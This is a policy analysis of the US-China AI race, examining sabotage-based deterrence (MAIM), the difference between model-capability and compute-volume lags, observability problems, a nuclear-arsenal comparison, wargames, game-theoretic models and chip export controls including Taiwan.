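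Deterrence would aim to stop one country from turning its AI lead into lasting dominance. A trailing country with one comparable model can respond with similar capabilities on tasks that need few copies, and it gives the leader reason to doubt that the lead will last. With enough compute to use the model widely, the trailing country could also defend its networks and keep up in research, which would be deterrence by denial. Sabotaging the leader's project requires much less AI, because missiles and hired saboteurs work without it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to choose sabotage, since it can't compete in AI any other way.

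### The sabotage proposal

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) proposes a theory of deterrence based on sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, might be able to disarm all the others. Its rivals could not trust a promise of restraint, so they would disable the project before it was finished. If every state expected this, none would race. The sabotage could range from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. To contain the sabotage, the paper recommends an agreed escalation ladder, data centres far from cities, and inspections.

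Despite its name, MAIM is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence, because it threatens to stop a project early rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) therefore argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that it can work even if the victim never identifies the saboteur. Their main red line is "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, giving rivals time to act. They also think a vague red line can deter, as American generals' vague threats of nuclear retaliation for severe cyberattacks seem to have done.

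### Which lag each step depends on

Whether a lead can become decisive depends on both lags. Delaney, and Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, questioned whether a lead could be decisive, partly because American and Chinese models are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country that automates its research could turn a few months into an insurmountable lead. The volume lag is the main reason to take this reply seriously, since total compute limits how many automated researchers and experiments a country can run.

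The rival's motive for sabotage also depends on both lags. A country that expects to copy each advance within months has little reason to risk a war over it. But Delaney notes that a shortage of compute might leave China uncompetitive even if it had the same models as the United States. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. All three have to happen for MAIM to work, and the chance of that is about 25% on these estimates, which are personal judgements.

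How a rival would sabotage the leader depends on the leader's compute volume. MIRI points out that developers can restart a spoiled training run from the last good copy. It also notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. The AI Futures Project's estimates for a six-week delay suggest that spoiling a single run might gain the saboteur only days, because research continues on the leader's other chips.

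A six-month setback would require far more destruction. At the growth rate estimated earlier, the American stock reaches about 31 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. To set it back six months, an attacker would have to destroy about a third of it, or about 10 million H100-equivalents. That is equivalent to eight or nine sites the size of Colossus 2, and chip factories would start replacing the losses at once. Mazarr, one of RAND's critics, reaches a similar conclusion in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, saying that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

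Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They add that defending against all this would slow the leader down. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also suggests that large pretraining runs could be relatively easy to sabotage, with the further condition that security must be good enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals, yet poor enough for rival states to watch and disrupt the work.

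Even a believable threat of sabotage might not stop the leader. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state which halts its programme ends up in much the same position as one whose rival sabotages it, since both lose the programme, so the leader may as well try to continue. MIRI concludes that MAIM would have to threaten wider punishment, which is more dangerous than denial.

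Mazarr proposes to make such attacks futile instead, by hiding, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure while both governments promise not to strike first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. A leader with plenty of chips can more easily maintain the spare capacity this requires. But hidden chips are harder to count, so a resilient leader may frighten its rival more.

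### What each side can see

A large stock of chips is much easier to observe than a better algorithm. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that frontier training relies on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure". Many chipmaking steps can each be done by only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods under international nuclear export rules has six to 59 manufacturers. Satellite images helped Epoch AI estimate the size of Huawei's Horinger site. Belfield warns that this advantage would shrink if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training over many sites.

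Satellite images cannot show what the chips are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a false alarm in which the United States sees China stockpiling chips and prepares for sabotage, when China is only building a national cloud service. In the opposite error, American spies overlook a new model design that needs few chips. CSIS expects China to hide important advances until they are complete, and thinks Washington might discover them one or two years late. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also says that one limit of the nuclear analogy is that thresholds are hard to observe.

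Outsiders know the public capability lag to within a few months, because anyone can test released models and download the open ones. They know much less about the models developers keep in-house, and those models would matter most in a crisis. Spying could fill this gap, but a spy who learns how advanced a rival's models are may also learn how to catch up. The leader therefore can't easily allow observation without giving away some of its capability lead.

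### Four combinations of the lags

The table applies these arguments to a leader and a rival. Its entries are inferences, because no country has yet faced a rival close to superintelligence.

| Capability lag | Volume lag | Leader's temptation | Rival's fear | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Cut safety work to protect a narrow lead | The leader automates research first | Both mistake ordinary releases or building work for a sprint |
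| Small | Large | Use its extra chips to pull away | Its models will keep up only for a while | The leader mistakes a good model for equal strength; the rival mistakes commercial data centres for a sprint |
| Large | Small | Exploit the better model while the lead lasts | An attack that its own models can't stop | The leader mistakes a temporary weakness for a lasting one |
| Large | Large | Demand concessions, or stop paying attention | Permanent subordination | The leader assumes that a rival weak in AI is harmless |

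When both lags are small, a few weeks could decide who automates research first, so each side has reason to hurry. But each can expect to copy the other soon, which weakens the case for an attack. The main danger is that one side mistakes a routine event for the decisive one.

The United States and China are in the second situation, with models four to eight months apart and a compute ratio of about seven to one. A Chinese planner who expects compute to determine the pace of automated research could conclude that China's position will never be better than it is now. An American official who looks only at test scores may decide that the chip controls have failed and tighten them. The Chinese planner would then see the tighter controls as confirmation that China's position will get worse.

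A rival with many chips but poor models can reach parity by stealing the file that contains the leader's model, because it can run thousands of copies the same day. The leader should therefore worry more about guarding its models than about counting the rival's data centres. The rival's fear of a sudden jump in the leader's capabilities is also realistic, as Britain's cyber tests showed such a jump between two generations of OpenAI models.

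If both lags are large, the rival can neither copy the leader quickly nor make much use of what it steals. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in this position, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's models. A lag in AI does not weaken a country's existing missiles. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable a whole nuclear arsenal, and thinks dozens of warheads might survive an attempt.

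### False alarm and false comfort

DeepSeek's R1 shocked financial markets in January 2025, and AI Frontiers quotes a report that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The alarm was partly justified, because R1 showed that a developer with far fewer chips could come close to a leading model and that American officials had not been watching closely enough. But it was not evidence that China had as much compute as the United States.

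Kimi K3 caused a stronger reaction in July 2026. Until then, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

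In broader tests, K3 was at least four months behind, and Moonshot had already paused new subscriptions for lack of chips when Chow's article appeared. Yet Chow found Washington debating access to American models, limits on Chinese ones, and the spread of American AI abroad. None of these debates concerned how widely China could use K3.

A good model is weak evidence about compute volume. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that China has secretly closed most of the compute gap. If it has, a model as good as K3 is 90% likely to appear. If it hasn't, the chance is still 70%, because one training run takes only a small share of the national stock. Seeing the model should raise the official's estimate from 20% to about 24%. These probabilities are invented, but the increase is small whenever a good model is likely either way.

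A mistaken alarm could still do harm. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* warns that states may escalate without meaning to when AI changes how they perceive the balance of power. In a passage that Mazarr quotes, Rehman and colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" because each side would watch the other's progress for signs of a threshold that nobody can define.

A large chip lead can cause the opposite error, which is to underestimate China. CSIS thinks one well-supplied Chinese laboratory matters more than national totals, and points out that nuclear deterrence does not require parity either. An American official who relied on the seven-to-one ratio could be surprised by a Chinese project that pooled the country's chips, or by a cyber operation that needed only a few copies of a strong model.

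The chip lead is a better reason for confidence about wide use of AI. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work, would not automatically make a country dominant. The country would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, which requires chips.

### One test and many warheads

The early nuclear arms race shows how demonstrating one weapon can differ from having a stockpile. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and one month after the first American test. The warhead counts come from Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who tracked the world's nuclear arsenals.

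| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 170 to 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 60 to 1 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | 12 to 1 |

Norris and Kristensen gave higher American figures in an earlier count, but these would not change the comparison much. A single test in 1949 closed the Soviet capability lag, while the volume lag remained enormous. The test came as a shock because the CIA had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Despite having 170 times as many warheads, the American government responded by racing harder, and within five months President Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

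The figures also show that a ratio can fall while a lag in years does not. The Soviet stock of 1955 lay between the American stocks of 1949 and 1950, so it was still five to six years behind. The American advantage had grown from 294 warheads in 1950 to 2,222 in 1955.

The comparison fails because each warhead needed its own plutonium or uranium and its own assembly, whereas another copy of an AI model costs nothing until someone runs it. Only chips limit how many copies a country can run, so chips are the closer equivalent of warheads. Lawfare likewise argues that AI capabilities will spread faster than past weapons did, because digital technology is easier to copy or reverse-engineer.

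Chips also differ from warheads in that they can help build something better. They can run the agents and experiments that produce the next model, while a stockpile of warheads does not help a country design a better bomb. A large volume lag today may therefore become a capability lag later. A small nuclear arsenal also deters in a way that a small number of AI agents does not, because five bombs that reach their targets destroy five cities whatever the other side owns.

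### Wargames and formal models

Few wargames or formal models of an AI race exist, and none of those described here was designed to vary the two lags separately. Much of the literature consists of essays, such as those in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025).

The largest collection of games comes from *Intelligence Rising*, in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and several technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws on 43 games and nearly 200 hours of play between 2020 and 2024. An elicitation expert interviewed the game's three senior facilitators about recurring patterns. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked to stop the leader from completing a radically transformative AI. Theft of models or research secrets was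 among the most common events. Attacks on chip supplies slowed AI progress without stopping it, and increased mistrust.

The facilitators' memories are weaker evidence than a record of every move, and the designers chose the rules under which attacks succeed. The game also combines researchers, data and chips into one score for research capacity, so it cannot show whether players attack because a rival has a better model or because it has more compute.

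*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of a RAND exercise about American decision-making. Participants first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company claimed to have reached it and asked for government support. Although everyone was given the same facts, participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action. MIRI's essay says that in its author's experience of tabletop exercises, American and Chinese sabotage slowed AI projects but never halted them.

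Two RAND studies use game theory. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two identical countries that each choose between a careful pace and a faster, riskier one. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives *A*, while the other receives *B* from adopting it later. In a simplified version of their game, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first by *d* and costs it *c* in added risk. It will accelerate if

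*d* × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

With *A* = 100, *B* = 20, *d* = 0.25 and *c* = 10, accelerating adds 20 to a country's expected payoff and subtracts 10, so both countries accelerate. Their chances are then even again, and each expects 50 instead of the 60 it would expect if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a similar game between the United States and China. Cooperation yields the most growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the game less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that both sides share, such as misuse or loss of control. These results follow from the assumed payoffs. They explain why a race might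 be hard to stop, but they don't show that any government sees the payoffs this way.

### Whether denying chips stabilises the race or provokes an attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends both deterring rivals and keeping advanced chips from spreading. Its supporters see the two as compatible because a leader with a secure advantage in volume has room to slow down for safety, while a rival with few chips would find it harder to race ahead in secret. MIRI argues for setting red lines earlier, when advanced chips are made or concentrated in data centres, because inspectors could see a violation long before anyone had a dangerous model. Belfield suggests offering access to chips in return for inspections, which would give the restricted country a reason to cooperate.

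The opposing argument is that a country that can't keep up has more reason to attack. Denying China chips leaves Beijing less able to rely on copying American advances, which removes one of the reasons Delaney gives for it to hold back. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the American controls as "systematically cutting off" Chinese companies from advanced AI hardware. A Chinese official who saw the controls the same way could regard sabotage as a response to an American attack on China's economy, even if Washington considers them defensive.

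In the simplified game, both arguments can be right. If a chip shortage prevents China from using AGI widely after someone else builds it, *B* falls for China. If *B* falls from 20 to zero, the gain from racing rises from 20 to 25, so China has more reason to race. But the shortage also reduces *d*, the amount by which sprinting improves China's chance of being first. If *d* falls from 0.25 to 0.08, the gain is only 8, less than the cost of 10, and racing is no longer worthwhile. Sabotage might still be worthwhile, because a chip shortage does little to limit China's ability to carry it out.

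Taiwan is the most dangerous place for this dispute because TSMC makes most of the chips there. By ChinaTalk's count, about two thirds of the compute available to Chinese companies came from foreign chips they had bought, smuggled or rented. A blockade that stopped TSMC's exports would therefore hurt China's AI industry too. The more of this supply the controls cut off, the fewer chips China would lose by blockading Taiwan and stopping exports to everyone else.

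Even so, a blockade would be a poor way for China to catch up. If it stopped all new American chips at the end of 2026 while Huawei kept producing at its 2026 rate, the ratio would fall from about 9.4 to 7.4 in the first year, and China would need about 30 years to catch up. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* similarly found that Taiwan came up often and mattered, but seldom decided a game. The calculation leaves out other motives for pressure on Taiwan, which long predate the chip controls.

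China's behaviour so far suggests that it does not regard the volume lag as an emergency. It has responded to the controls with smuggling, rented chips and investment in its own industry, and no public evidence links it to an attack on an American data centre. Beijing reportedly held back 600,000 H200s in 2026, which it would hardly have done if it expected a chip shortage to end China's independence. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which wide use matters as much as the best model. That view could change quickly if automated research began to widen the lead of American models over Chinese ones.
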